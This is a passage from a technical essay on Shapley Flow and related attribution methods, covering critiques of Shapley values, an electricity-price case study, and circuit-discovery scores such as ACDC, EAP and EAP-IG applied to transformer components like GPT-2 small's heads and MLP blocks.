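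Redundancy remains a difficulty because, as Janzing and colleagues emphasize, a set of edges can have a positive strength even if each edge in it has a strength of zero. For example, let the output be the majority of three copies of one fair coin flip. If we cut one edge, the other two copies still match and determine the majority, so each edge has a strength of zero. If we cut two, the random values that replace those copies both differ from the remaining copy a quarter of the time and change the majority, so the two edges together have a strength of about 0.42 bits.

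This measure doesn't replace edge credit, because it describes a whole population rather than one change from $x'$ to $x$. It also depends only on how the receiving node responds to its parents and how those parents are distributed. Shapley Flow measures an edge's contribution to the final output, so an edge can be strong by this measure and get no credit if later nodes don't depend on the receiving node.

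### General objections to Shapley values

Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of feature importance, partly because it is unclear what an average over all coalitions means. Each marginal contribution has a clear meaning, since it measures how much the output changes when we add one feature to a particular coalition. People usually care about some of these changes more than others.

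Kumar and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton about beetles whose wings grow unusually long at certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. Lipton argues that the temperature explains the long wings better than either mutation does, because only the temperature is necessary. Kumar and colleagues think that splitting the credit among all three conflicts with this judgement. The conflict seems smaller than they suggest, because for a beetle with both mutations, compared with one that has neither and lives at another temperature, the Shapley value gives ⅔ to the temperature and ⅙ to each mutation, as in the glove game. Single cuts match Lipton's view more closely, since cutting the temperature alone removes the whole effect and cutting one mutation alone changes nothing.

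Another objection is to linearity, which Kumar and colleagues state as additivity. They cite a game theory textbook that calls this axiom "not nearly so innocent" as symmetry and the dummy condition. Additivity works well for linear models, but for a product of independent features with averages of 0, every feature gets an equal share whatever its value.

Suppose two inputs of 10 and 0.1 are multiplied to give an output of 1. Each input gets a credit of ½. This equal split is reasonable if we are asking how much of the output needed each input, because returning either one to its average of 0 removes the whole output. It is less helpful to someone deciding which input to change next. Adding 0.1 to the smaller input doubles the output, while adding 0.1 to the larger one raises it by only 0.01.

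Credit can even mislead someone making such a decision. In another of their examples, the model is $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, and $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0. A person with $x = 1$ gets an output of 2, so the only feature has a credit of 2. That person might conclude that increasing $x$ would help, but the output is already at its maximum.

Kumar and colleagues cite two studies of how people use SHAP values. In one, by Harmanpreet Kaur and others, many data scientists misunderstood what the values represent but still used them to judge whether a model was ready for deployment. In the other, by Hilde Weerts and others, SHAP explanations did not measurably help people assess whether predictions were correct. We would need a similar study of Shapley Flow to know whether edge credits are easier or harder to understand than SHAP values.

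### Can credits predict a model's behaviour?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a theorem that formalises concerns of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider a user who sees only a model's attributions and must decide between two claims about its behaviour near an input, such as whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. The theorem covers methods, including SHAP, whose credits add up to the output minus its average over the background, and which treat each feature separately when the model is a sum of one-feature functions. For sufficiently flexible models, including neural networks of reasonable size, no way of using these attributions can guarantee better results than random guessing.

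If a model's only input $x$ changes from 0 to 1, the credit is 1 for both $f(x) = x$ and $f(x) = 3x - 2x^2$, because both outputs also change from 0 to 1. But if we increase $x$ slightly above 1, the first output rises and the second falls. The credit depends only on the outputs at the two ends of the change, so it contains no information about how the output behaves nearby.

The theorem applies directly to Shapley Flow on a flat graph, where the credits are the SHAP values. But it concerns changes near the foreground input, and a cut returns an edge all the way to its background value. In the one-input example, the credit of 1 correctly predicts the effect of the cut for both functions. The failures in the OR, AND and XOR examples come instead from the interaction between edges.

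Bilodeau and colleagues describe a practical case that is closer to cutting an edge. Researchers studying clinical trials wanted to know whether removing certain eligibility criteria would change the hazard ratio, a measure of how a treatment affects survival. They concluded that criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect. A value of zero does not by itself justify this conclusion, because positive and negative contributions can cancel out, as they do in the XOR example. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and running the model repeatedly to answer it.

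Other critics judge credits by whether a feature helps guarantee a prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) considers sets of feature values that guarantee the prediction but would stop doing so if we removed any one value. It calls a feature relevant if it occurs in at least one such set. The paper proves that, for functions with any number of yes-or-no inputs, irrelevant features can get larger Shapley values than relevant ones. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that relevant features can get a Shapley value of zero.

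We can see part of the problem with the OR model when the inputs are 1 and 0 and all four input combinations are equally likely in the background. The average output is ¾ and the explained output is 1. The Shapley values are ⅜ for the first input and −⅛ for the second, even though changing the second has no effect while the first is 1. The second share is negative because learning that the second input is 0 lowers the expected output when we don't yet know the first.

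*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that the averages include coalitions that should not count, and concludes that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed for explaining models. That conclusion is too broad, because the value of −⅛ correctly describes a share of the difference from the average output. It misleads only if someone reads it as evidence that the second input affects this prediction.

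Sun and colleagues similarly defend attribution as a separate task from estimating causal effects. In their example, a person's body-mass index rises from 25 to 30 and their sleep falls from 7 hours to 5. On average, the change in body-mass index alone raises the risk of a heart attack by 5 percentage points, and the change in sleep alone raises it by 4. For this person, the two together raise it by 11 points, and in attribution all 11 must be divided between the two changes.

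If the average effects also hold for this person, Shapley's rule gives 6 points to body-mass index and 5 to sleep. But restoring the old body-mass index would lower the risk by 7 points, and restoring the old amount of sleep would lower it by 6. The shares add up to the 11-point increase, but they understate how much the person would lower the risk by reversing either change alone.

### Electricity prices during the energy crisis

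Schreyer, Tausendfreund and colleagues used both approaches in *Understanding the European energy crisis through structural causal models* (2025) to study why electricity prices in France rose almost fourfold during the crisis, although the country generates little electricity from gas. They drew a causal graph from their knowledge of the market, with variables such as gas prices, demand, weather and nuclear plant availability.

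Their first model was linear. For each direct cause of the electricity price, they multiplied its coefficient by the change in its average from before the crisis to during it. In a linear model, this product is the Shapley Flow credit of the edge from that cause to the price, with the earlier average as background. The gas price contributed more than €110 per megawatt-hour in France and more than €65 in Spain. According to this model, cutting the edge from the gas price to the electricity price would lower the average electricity price by the same amounts.

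They then trained non-linear models and computed Shapley Flow credits for 1,000 inputs, using 96 background inputs and 750 sampled orderings. The credits showed effects that the linear model could not represent. In cold weather, for example, warmer air lowered the French price by reducing the demand for electric heating. This effect levelled off above 10 degrees Celsius and reversed above 20 degrees, probably because of air conditioning. River flow affected the price through nuclear plants mainly when the flow was too low to supply enough cooling water.

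Schreyer and colleagues used these credits to check whether the model had learned plausible relationships. To answer what-if questions, they changed the model's inputs and ran it again. Spain capped the price of gas for power plants from June 2022 to February 2023. With the capped gas prices, the model predicted an average electricity price of €123.92 per megawatt-hour, and with uncapped gas prices it predicted €195.62. The difference of €71.70 is close to the €67.61 that other researchers estimated with a model of the market's supply curves.

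A similar test for France raised nuclear availability by 10 gigawatts throughout 2022. The average predicted price fell from €278.28 to €247.10, but the effect varied widely, and on one summer day the average fell by €167.27. The extra nuclear power lowered the price most when it could replace all the gas-fired generation and imports. At other times, gas plants still had a decisive effect on the price. When interactions are this strong, an edge's credit cannot replace a new run of the model, although the new run is only as reliable as the model's predictions for unusual combinations of inputs.

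## Residual streams and attention edges as a graph

Schreyer and colleagues had to draw their causal graph from what they knew about the electricity market. In a transformer, the code determines which parts read from which, so the edges are known. But we can draw the same network as more than one graph, and the choice of graph can change the credit each edge receives.

### Two drawings of one stream

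All heads and MLP blocks read from the residual stream and add their outputs to it. We can make each successive state of the stream a node in the graph. A state sends its value to the next components, and a skip edge carries the same value directly to the next state, which adds the components' outputs to it. Every path to the output passes through every state, so the graph is nearly a chain. If we include the components in the state nodes, it becomes a plain chain, and each edge gets the whole change in output, as in the earlier chain of four copies.

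The other way is to leave out the states. A state is the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs, so we can replace it with one edge for each term. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, give the rule that a component computing $f(a+b)$ gets one edge from $a$ and one from $b$. Each component then has direct edges from every earlier component. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, point out that running the network as this unrolled graph would be inefficient, but the graph represents the same computation and shows both direct and indirect routes. An attention head reads the stream separately for its queries, keys and values, so each earlier component has three edges to the head.

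GPT-2 small, a language model that researchers often use for this kind of work, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP block each. Together with the embedding and the output, that makes 158 nodes. A head with $l$ layers before it reads from $1 + 13l$ components through each of its three inputs. The MLP block in the same layer also reads from that layer's 12 heads, so it has $13 + 13l$ incoming edges. The output has 157. The total is

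$$36\sum_{l=0}^{11}(1+13l) + \sum_{l=0}^{11}(13+13l) + 157 = 31{,}320 + 1{,}014 + 157 = 32{,}491$$

*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) gives the same number. It also gives 386,713 edges for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which matches this calculation for 16 layers of 32 heads.

A boundary at mid-depth puts the embedding and the first six layers on the data side, which then has 79 components. Each component has 223 edges across the boundary, going to the three inputs of each of the 72 later heads, to six MLP blocks and to the output. The cut therefore contains $79 \times 223 = 17{,}617$ edges, more than half of those in the graph. The other drawings have much smaller cuts.

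| Drawing of GPT-2 small | Edges in the graph | Edges in the cut at mid-depth |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chain, one state per layer | 13 | 1 |
| Two stream states per layer, with components attached | 625 | 37 |
| Unrolled, one input per head | 11,611 | 6,241 |
| Unrolled, separate queries, keys and values | 32,491 | 17,617 |

A boundary can also pass through the middle of a layer, with some of its heads on each side. The unrolled graph has 49,153 boundaries, including these.

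### Who reads first

The earlier example with three interchangeable inputs shows that the two drawings can give different results. Suppose the inputs are three MLP blocks in successive layers that all detect the same feature of the embedding, and the output rises from 0 to 1 if at least one of them detects it.

In the unrolled graph, the embedding has a direct edge to each of the three blocks, and each edge gets ⅓ of the credit. In the graph with stream states, the two later blocks share a skip edge past the earliest one, so the edge to the earliest block gets ½ and the edges to the other two get ¼ each. With one such block in each of 12 layers, the earliest would get ½ and each of the last two 1/2,048, although all 12 have the same function.

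Redundancy of this kind seems to be common in real models. In a standard test, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went out, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is "Ann". Chen, Jin and colleagues found two sets of edges that each made the right name more probable than the wrong one in every test sentence, with all other edges set to zero. The sets had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. When so many edges can substitute for one another, a rule that favours early layers could seriously distort the credit each edge receives, so the unrolled graph is the better choice.

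### How finely to split a component

The unrolled graph does not determine what counts as one component. Suppose a single source feeds three signals, $A_1$, $A_2$ and $B$, and the output rises from 0 to 1 only when all three arrive. In each ordering, the last to arrive gets all the credit. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are halves of one component $A$ and we draw $A$ as a single node, $A$ and $B$ each come last in half of the orderings and get ½. If we draw the halves as separate nodes, each of the three signals comes last in a third of the orderings. $A$ now gets ⅔ in total and $B$ gets ⅓, even though the network is the same.

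The effect grows with the number of parts. An MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden neurons. If the output needed all of them and $B$, splitting the block into neurons would reduce $B$'s credit from ½ to 1/3,073.

Splitting an edge can have the same effect as splitting a node. Suppose a component sends its output to a head and an MLP block, and the final output needs both. With one edge to the head, each edge gets ½. If we instead draw separate edges to the head's queries, keys and values, and the head needs the new value in all three, then the final output needs all four edges and each gets ¼. The head's edges now get ¾ together, and the edge to the MLP block gets ¼. Separate query, key and value edges therefore add detail to the GPT-2 graph, but they can also shift credit from MLP blocks to heads.

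Grouping prevents the shift, as with the Owen values on trees. If we keep a node for $A$ and let it feed $A_1$ and $A_2$, $A$ still gets ½, of which $A_1$ and $A_2$ each get ¼. When the effects of the parts add up, splitting causes no shift even without grouping.

The analyst has to choose which units to use as nodes, because the architecture doesn't determine them. Tan and colleagues mention graphs whose nodes are single neurons, which can have billions of edges even for fairly small language models. In the 32,491-edge graph of GPT-2 small, each node covers all token positions. Using separate nodes for each position would raise the number of edges to almost half a million for a 15-token prompt. An edge credit in a transformer is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which units the analyst chose and how they were grouped.

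### What carries over

Several problems with causal graphs don't arise here, because we already know the edges, no hidden common cause can be missing from the graph, and we don't need noise nodes. The background is a second prompt, usually with the same number of tokens so that the positions correspond. We can also cut an edge by giving the receiving component the value from the background run, whereas a hospital can't switch off the effect of age on blood pressure.

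The main guarantees also hold. Wang and colleagues note that a model in a causal graph can itself be expanded into a graph, and their proofs don't require the nodes to stand for real-world variables. For any pair of prompts, the credits in each of the 49,153 cuts add up to the change in the chosen logit or difference of logits. At every head and MLP block, the credit coming in equals the credit going out.

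The credits are harder to interpret, however. Anyone can understand an edge from a sprinkler to wet pavement, but an edge between two heads in GPT-2 small carries 768 numbers for each token, and its credit gives no information about what they mean. Wang and colleagues left open how to explore the credits when the graph is complex. A ten-edge diagram like theirs would show only a tiny part of a cut with 17,617 edges.

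### Normalisation ties the edges together

In a residual stream without normalisation, the contributions of earlier components add up at the input of a later one. Tan and colleagues describe each residual edge by a "virtual weight", the product of the sender's output matrix and the receiver's input matrix. This matrix determines how much of the sender's output the receiver can read. The description is exact for the transformers in their experiments because they have no normalisation layers.

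Most language models rescale the stream before each component reads it, and the scale depends on everything in the stream. For example, suppose two components write in perpendicular directions. The first component's output changes from 9 to 16 and the second's from 0 to 12. The receiving component divides the combined vector by its length and reads only the first direction. Its reading falls from $9/9 = 1$ to $16/20 = 0.8$.

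| Order of arrival | Reading after each message | Credit for the first component | Credit for the second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component, then second | 1, then 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Second component, then first | 0.6, then 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Average | | 0.1 | −0.3 |

Without normalisation, the reading would rise by 7, and all the credit would go to the first component. With normalisation, most of the change comes from the second component, even though it writes nothing in the direction being read. Its credit of −0.3 is correct because it weakens the signal, but someone who looked only at the virtual weights would expect 0.

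The usual solution, according to Tan and colleagues, is to treat normalisation as part of the receiving component. The graph then remains an exact description of the network, but edges into the same component interact. Tan and colleagues also derive a general formula for small changes. Let $\Delta m_1$ and $\Delta m_2$ be the changes that two edges make to the same input, and let $Q$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure with respect to that input. The effect of both changes together, minus the sum of their separate effects, is approximately

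$$I(e_1, e_2) \approx \Delta m_1^{\top} Q\, \Delta m_2$$

If everything after the input is linear, $Q$ is zero and the edges don't interact. Otherwise, the interaction depends on both messages and on the rest of the network, so we can't always assess edges one by one. Wu and Barez also warn that the effect of corrupting two edges together is generally not the sum of their individual effects. A Shapley rule divides such interactions among the edges.

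### Inputs that neither run produced

Partway through a Shapley Flow run, some of a component's incoming edges carry clean values while others still carry corrupted ones. The last MLP block of GPT-2 small has 156 incoming edges, so there are about $10^{47}$ possible combinations of clean and corrupted values. Only two of these, all clean and all corrupted, occur when the model runs normally.

In the earlier prompts about the Colosseum and the Louvre, the block could receive one head's output from the Rome prompt and another head's output from the Paris prompt. Its response to this mixture may have little to do with how it handles either prompt, and later components then receive an output that occurs in neither run. Frye and colleagues' objection to unrealistic inputs therefore also applies inside the network.

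Patching a single edge also creates a mixture of clean and corrupted values, but it changes only one edge. Shapley Flow's average over orderings also includes states in which half the edges carry clean values and half carry corrupted ones. Using prompts that differ in only one word should help, because most edges then carry similar values in both runs.

### Values and the weights that select them

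Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, give the standard formula for a head. With $Q$, $K$ and $V$ for the matrices of queries, keys and values and $d_k$ for the length of a key, it is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The softmax function turns the scores in the fraction into the attention weights. For a prompt of 15 tokens, a head in a language model computes 120 weights, one for each token paired with itself or an earlier token. The model computes these weights anew for every prompt, so they are values in the computation, like the outputs of an MLP block, even though researchers often draw them as lines between tokens that look like the edges of a graph.

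A boundary that passes through a head must therefore cut two kinds of edges, those that carry values and those that carry the attention weights computed from queries and keys. For example, suppose a head passes on an earlier token's value only if the query matches that token's key. We can represent this as a product $q \cdot k \cdot v$, with all three numbers changing from 0 to 1. If $q$, $k$ and $v$ are separate sources, each gets a credit of ⅓. If we move the boundary to just after the attention weight $q \cdot k$, the edge from the weight gets ⅔ and the edge from the value gets ⅓. If we instead treated the weight as a source of its own, it would get only ½, for the same reason that $A$ got ½ as one node and ⅔ as two.

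If we instead hold the attention weight at its foreground value in both runs, the value vector gets all the credit, and the explanation leaves out why the head attended to that token. Anthropic's researchers report a similar gap in their attribution graphs on the Transformer Circuits Thread. These graphs represent a model's computation as influences between interpretable features, and attention heads carry many of these influences from one token to another. The original graphs left out key information about how the model computes attention, and a later update added a way to decompose attention.

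Attention weights add up to 1, so changing one token's key also changes the weights on all the other tokens. Key edges at different positions therefore interact, much as residual edges do under normalisation.

### Attention flow is a different method

A search of preprints and the web found no work that applies Shapley Flow itself to transformer components, but the search did not cover every paper that cites the method. Wang and colleagues designed Shapley Flow for relationships among a model's inputs. They contrast it with conductance and DeepLIFT, two methods for the inside of neural networks that rely on implicit assumptions of linearity and continuity. Singal and colleagues list neural networks as an application of the recursive Shapley value in their slides, but their published tests use small causal graphs.

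Two papers with similar names solve maximum-flow problems instead. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), Abnar and Zuidema treat attention weights as capacities, which limit the flow along each edge, and compute the maximum flow between tokens in different layers. They average the weights over all heads in a layer and add extra weights for the residual connections. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) uses different capacities.

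Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) that these flows are Shapley values if the players all belong to one layer and the payoff is the total flow. This holds because the flow is computed only once, for the entire graph, so removing a player lowers the total by that player's own outflow, whichever other players are present. Every ordering therefore gives the same shares, and averaging over orderings returns the original flows. In *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022), Metzger, Siber and colleagues extend the approach to models with a decoder, the part that generates text, and use input tokens as players.

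Eggen and colleagues also build their games from attention weights, each multiplied by the positive part of its gradient. In the simplest version, a coalition of tokens is worth the sum of its members' scores, so each token's Shapley value is again its own score. They describe this as a proxy for the real model that is useful only if it captures the relevant behaviour.

All of these methods divide a quantity derived from attention, while Shapley Flow divides the change in a model's output between two runs. MLP blocks have no attention weights, so they cannot receive separate credit in a graph built from attention weights.

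### A three-player game inside each head

Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, come closer to crediting the edges of a transformer. They compare a clean prompt, such as one asking for the capital of France, with a corrupted one about Italy. They also run the model on the words "Paris" and "Rome" alone and subtract one final stream state from the other. The difference, $\Delta r$, is the direction that separates the two answers. If $\Delta o_c$ is the change in a component's output between the prompts and $W_c$ is the matrix that writes this output into the stream, the component's score is

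$$S_c = \Bigl\langle \Delta o_c,\ \frac{W_c^{\top}\Delta r}{\lVert \Delta r \rVert} \Bigr\rangle$$

The scores add up to the total change of the stream in that direction.

To divide a head's score among its inputs, Saurez and colleagues play a game with three players: queries, keys and values. They run the head with clean activations for the players in a coalition and corrupted activations for the others, then measure how well its output aligns with the answer direction. Three players form eight coalitions, so exact calculation is easy. With $S_{QK}$ for the score when only queries and keys are clean, and so on, the query's share is

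$$\phi_Q = \tfrac{1}{3}[S_Q - S_\emptyset] + \tfrac{1}{6}[S_{QK} - S_K] + \tfrac{1}{6}[S_{QV} - S_V] + \tfrac{1}{3}[S_{QKV} - S_{KV}]$$

In the product example above, only the last bracket is non-zero, and the query gets ⅓.

The next step connects the head to earlier components. For each of the three inputs, Saurez and colleagues project the outputs of all earlier components onto the direction that matters for that input. Component $i$ supplies a fraction $R_{i \to j}$ of the signal to head $j$, and the fractions for each input add up to 1. The edge score combines them:

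$$E_{i \to j} = S_j\bigl(\phi_Q R^{(Q)}_{i \to j} + \phi_K R^{(K)}_{i \to j} + \phi_V R^{(V)}_{i \to j}\bigr)$$

Working backwards from the last layer, they add these scores to the importance of the earlier components.

The scores of the edges into a head add up to $S_j$ only if the three Shapley values are first rescaled to add up to 1. The name "Shapley ratios" in the paper's algorithm suggests that the program does this. But the printed algorithm then multiplies each edge score by the head's importance a second time, so a head with an importance of 3 would pass back a total of 9. Without that extra factor, the procedure would conserve flow at every head.

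Even then, the method would differ from Shapley Flow, which delivers the edges one at a time and recomputes everything downstream. The method switches all of a head's queries at once and divides the credit among earlier components by a linear projection. Its payoff is the alignment of one head's output with a direction, which need not match the change in the model's final output.

Saurez and colleagues tested the resulting circuits on three tasks, including the one with two names, and on four models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. They measured the distance between each circuit's behaviour and the full model's at a range of circuit sizes. Across 11 combinations of model and task, the distance was always larger than for the better of two gradient-based methods. Compared with the simpler gradient method, the distance was smaller once, equal three times and larger seven times. On GPT-2 small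 and the task with two names, the distance was 0.06, against 0.03 for both gradient methods. They did not aim to beat these methods, and the results show that their scores find useful circuits. But the tests evaluate whole circuits, so they don't show whether Shapley weights for queries, keys and values work better than equal weights.

In GPT-2 small, the heads that copy the right name to the output get most of their credit through their queries, while the heads that steer them away from the repeated name get most of theirs through their keys. This fits the roles that earlier research assigned to these heads, but how the credit is split among queries, keys and values also depends on the pair of prompts. If both prompts gave a head the same keys and values, its queries would get all the credit, however much the head relied on its keys and values.

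Saurez and colleagues simplified the procedure by ignoring normalisation and tracing only the last token position. A head at that position takes most of its keys and values from earlier tokens, so the method leaves out how components at those tokens produced the keys and values. A full set of edge credits would have to cover how information moves between tokens.

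## The cost in a transformer and the cheaper edge scores

Exact Shapley Flow credits are infeasible to compute even for GPT-2 small, because a depth-first ordering follows every path from the embedding to the output, so the amount of computation depends on the number of paths. Methods such as *Circuit Fingerprints* therefore take shortcuts.

Suppose $T$ paths lead to the start of a layer, and each head has a single input. Each of the 12 heads adds $T$ more, so $13T$ paths lead to the MLP block. The block doubles this to $26T$ at the start of the next layer. There is one path at the embedding, so 12 layers give $26^{12}$ paths. Larger units lower this number, and separate query, key and value inputs raise it.

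| Units in GPT-2 small | Edges | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 91 | 4,096 |
| Attention blocks and MLP blocks | 325 | 16.8 million |
| Heads and MLP blocks, one input per head | 11,611 | $9.5 \times 10^{16}$ |
| Heads and MLP blocks, separate queries, keys and values | 32,491 | $2.7 \times 10^{22}$ |

With one input per head, a computer that followed a billion paths per second would need about three years for a single ordering. Counted the same way, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has about $1.3 \times 10^{29}$ paths.

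### Early edges are cheap

Some edges take much less computation to score than others. Because credits agree at every boundary, we can treat everything after an edge as a black box, as Wang and colleagues do in their proof. We then follow paths only as far as the edge's sender and run the rest of the model once before and once after each message.

If we number the layers from 0, a head in layer $l$ changes $26^l$ times during one ordering, so each edge that leaves it carries $26^l$ messages. That is one message in layer 0, 26 in layer 1 and 17,576 in layer 3, but $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ in layer 11. We could therefore estimate credits for edges in the first few layers, but important steps often happen later. For example, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and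 colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier research attributed this comparison to MLP blocks in late layers.

### Reducing the number of paths

If we use whole layers as nodes, one ordering takes about as much computation as 340 ordinary runs of the model, plus 4,096 readings of the output. Splitting each layer into an attention block and an MLP block raises the computation to about 700,000 runs. A layer's credit also doesn't show how credit is divided among its heads, and it need not equal the sum of the credits the heads would get as separate nodes.

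Another option is to explain only one boundary, such as the one at mid-depth. If we treat the 79 components before it as independent sources and give each head one input, one ordering takes 6,241 runs of the upper half of the model, one for each edge in the cut. But the credits may then disagree with those at other boundaries. In the earlier example with $Y = A \cdot B^2$, explaining only one boundary would make $M$ change in one step, so its two edges would get 4 and 4 instead of 3 and 5.

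We could also prune the graph first. A circuit is a small set of edges that reproduces a model's behaviour on some task while all other edges carry corrupted values. We could run Shapley Flow on the circuit alone, and we can count the circuit's paths in advance with one pass through the graph. The credits would add up to the change in the circuit's output. If the circuit recovers 85 percent of the model's behaviour, the credits would not explain the other 15 percent.

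If we sample paths, we can compute each one's contribution with about two partial runs of the model per node, because the contribution depends only on which edges came earlier at each node along the path. But a path drawn uniformly from the $9.5 \times 10^{16}$ passes through 17 components on average, and only 11,455 paths pass through two or fewer. If a few short paths account for most of the effect, a uniform sample will almost certainly miss them. We could draw short paths more often and correct for this with weights, but the estimates would still be unreliable if many long paths each contributed a little. Pruning seems the most practical of these options, but choosing the edges requires a score that takes less compute than Shapley Flow.

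### Cutting edges one by one

The simplest such score, edge patching, is the effect of cutting the edge in the clean run. With $m_e$ and $m'_e$ for the messages that edge $e$ carries in the clean and corrupted runs, and $y$ for the output, the score is

$$s_{\text{patch}}(e) = y_{\text{clean}} - y_{\text{clean}}(m_e \to m'_e)$$

This is the edge's marginal contribution when it joins last. Scoring all edges of GPT-2 small takes 32,491 runs, plus the clean and corrupted runs.

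Conmy and colleagues' algorithm ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) also cuts edges one at a time, but it leaves an edge out for good if cutting it makes little difference. It starts at the output and works back towards the input. Let $G$ be the full model and $H$ the model in which only the edges not yet removed carry clean messages. ACDC removes $e$ if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus \{e\}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

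Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, averaged over the prompts, and $\tau$ is a threshold the user chooses. The left side measures the contribution of $e$ to the set of remaining edges, for one order of testing.

Unlike edge patching, ACDC can handle redundant edges like those in the OR example. It removes whichever edge it tests first, then keeps the other because it has become necessary. The result correctly shows that one edge is enough, but not that the removed edge would also have been enough. Conmy and colleagues report one case where the testing order affected their results.

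For the task with the years, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. It did less well on the task with two names, where some heads make the right answer less likely. ACDC missed these heads when it used the difference in logits as its measure. Shapley Flow would give such heads negative credit, but a search for edges that help performance tends to discard them.

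### Estimating every cut from one gradient

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all cuts at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to circuit discovery. For an edge into component $v$, the score is

$$s_{\text{EAP}}(e) = (m_e - m'_e)^{\top}\, \nabla_v y_{\text{clean}}$$

The gradient $\nabla_v y$ is the rate at which the output changes with each number in the input of $v$. One backward pass computes the gradients for all components, so EAP needs only that pass and two forward passes. EAP assumes that the output changes at a constant rate between the clean message and the corrupted one. It therefore estimates the same quantity as edge patching, the marginal contribution of an edge that joins last.

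The estimates can be poor. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores explained only 27 percent of the variance in edge-patching scores and tended to be about twice as large. EAP also fails completely when the metric is the KL divergence from the clean run. The divergence is at its minimum in the clean run, so its gradient there is zero and every edge scores zero.

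Even so, on two of three tasks, EAP came closer than ACDC to the circuits that researchers had found by hand. Syed and colleagues call this surprising, since EAP approximates the kind of measurement that ACDC makes directly. EAP may do well because ranking edges only requires separating large effects from small ones. On the documentation task, running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges worked better than EAP alone.

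As published, ACDC tests each edge once, so the number of runs grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Syed and colleagues overstate this growth when they write that it is exponential in the number of nodes.

### Where first-order scores leak

Shapley Flow conserves credit at every component, but EAP generally does not. To calculate how much credit EAP loses or gains at a component, let $\Delta u$ and $\Delta o$ be the changes in the component's input and output between the corrupted and clean runs. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the component's output with respect to its input, and $g$ the gradient of the final output with respect to the component's output, both evaluated in the clean run.

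The messages on the incoming edges add up to the component's input, so by the chain rule their scores add up to $(J \Delta u)^{\top} g$. All outgoing edges carry the same change $\Delta o$, and their gradients add up to $g$, so their scores add up to $\Delta o^{\top} g$. The leak is the difference:

$$\text{credit out} - \text{credit in} = (\Delta o - J \Delta u)^{\top} g$$

The bracket is the gap between the component's true change and its linear prediction. For a head, $J \Delta u$ is the sum of the predictions for its queries, keys and values. EAP conserves flow at a component if the component behaves linearly between the two runs, or if the gap has no first-order effect on the output. Attention, normalisation and MLP blocks are non-linear, so most components will not conserve flow. We can calculate the resulting imbalance without extra runs, which makes it a convenient warning sign.

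For example, suppose a source $X$ changes from 0 to 1, a component computes $C = X^2$, and the output is $Y = C^2$. The output rises by 1. EAP scores the edge into $C$ at 4 and the edge out of $C$ at 2. The linear prediction is that $C$ rises by 2, but it rises by only 1. The gradient of $Y$ with respect to $C$ is 2 at $C = 1$, so the leak is $(1 - 2) \cdot 2 = -2$.

The edge scores in a graph without leaks can still add up to the wrong total. In the example with $Y = A \cdot B^2$, $M$ and its two copies are linear, so EAP conserves flow at each of them. But it gives 8 to the edge from $M$ to $A$ and 16 to the edge from $M$ to $B$, a total of 24, while $Y$ changes by only 8.

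### Gradients between the two runs

A gradient at one point gives no information about the rest of the change. The method of integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan developed for model inputs, averages gradients along a straight line from the background input to the foreground input. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combine it with edge attribution patching and call the result EAP-IG. With $x'$ and $x$ for the token embeddings of the two prompts, they run the model on $n$ blends $x_k = x' + \frac{k}{n}(x - x')$ and score each edge by

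$$s_{\text{EAP-IG}}(e) = (m_e - m'_e)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_v y(x_k)$$

With $n = 1$, the only blend is the clean prompt, and the formula reduces to EAP. Hanna and colleagues use five steps. The additional steps also make the KL divergence usable, because its gradient is generally not zero at the blended inputs.

Hanna and colleagues present EAP-IG as a better estimate of edge patching, but it measures something slightly different. Edge patching changes one edge while all the others keep their clean messages. Each gradient in EAP-IG measures the effect of a small change along an edge when the whole prompt is partway between corrupted and clean. This is an advantage when edges are redundant. If the output is $a + b - ab$, a smooth version of OR, and both inputs change from 0 to 1, edge patching and EAP give each edge 0. With many steps, EAP-IG gives each edge close to ½,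 which is the credit Shapley Flow assigns.

EAP-IG still leaks, because it multiplies the average gradient by the total change in a message, and most of that change may occur where the gradient is unusually large or small. Conductance avoids the problem by multiplying each gradient by the change that takes place at that point. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, introduced it for hidden units and describe it as the flow of attribution through a unit. The same formula works for an edge. If $x_t$ moves along the line from $x'$ to $x$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1, and $m_e(t)$ is the message that $e$ carries at $x_t$, the edge's conductance is

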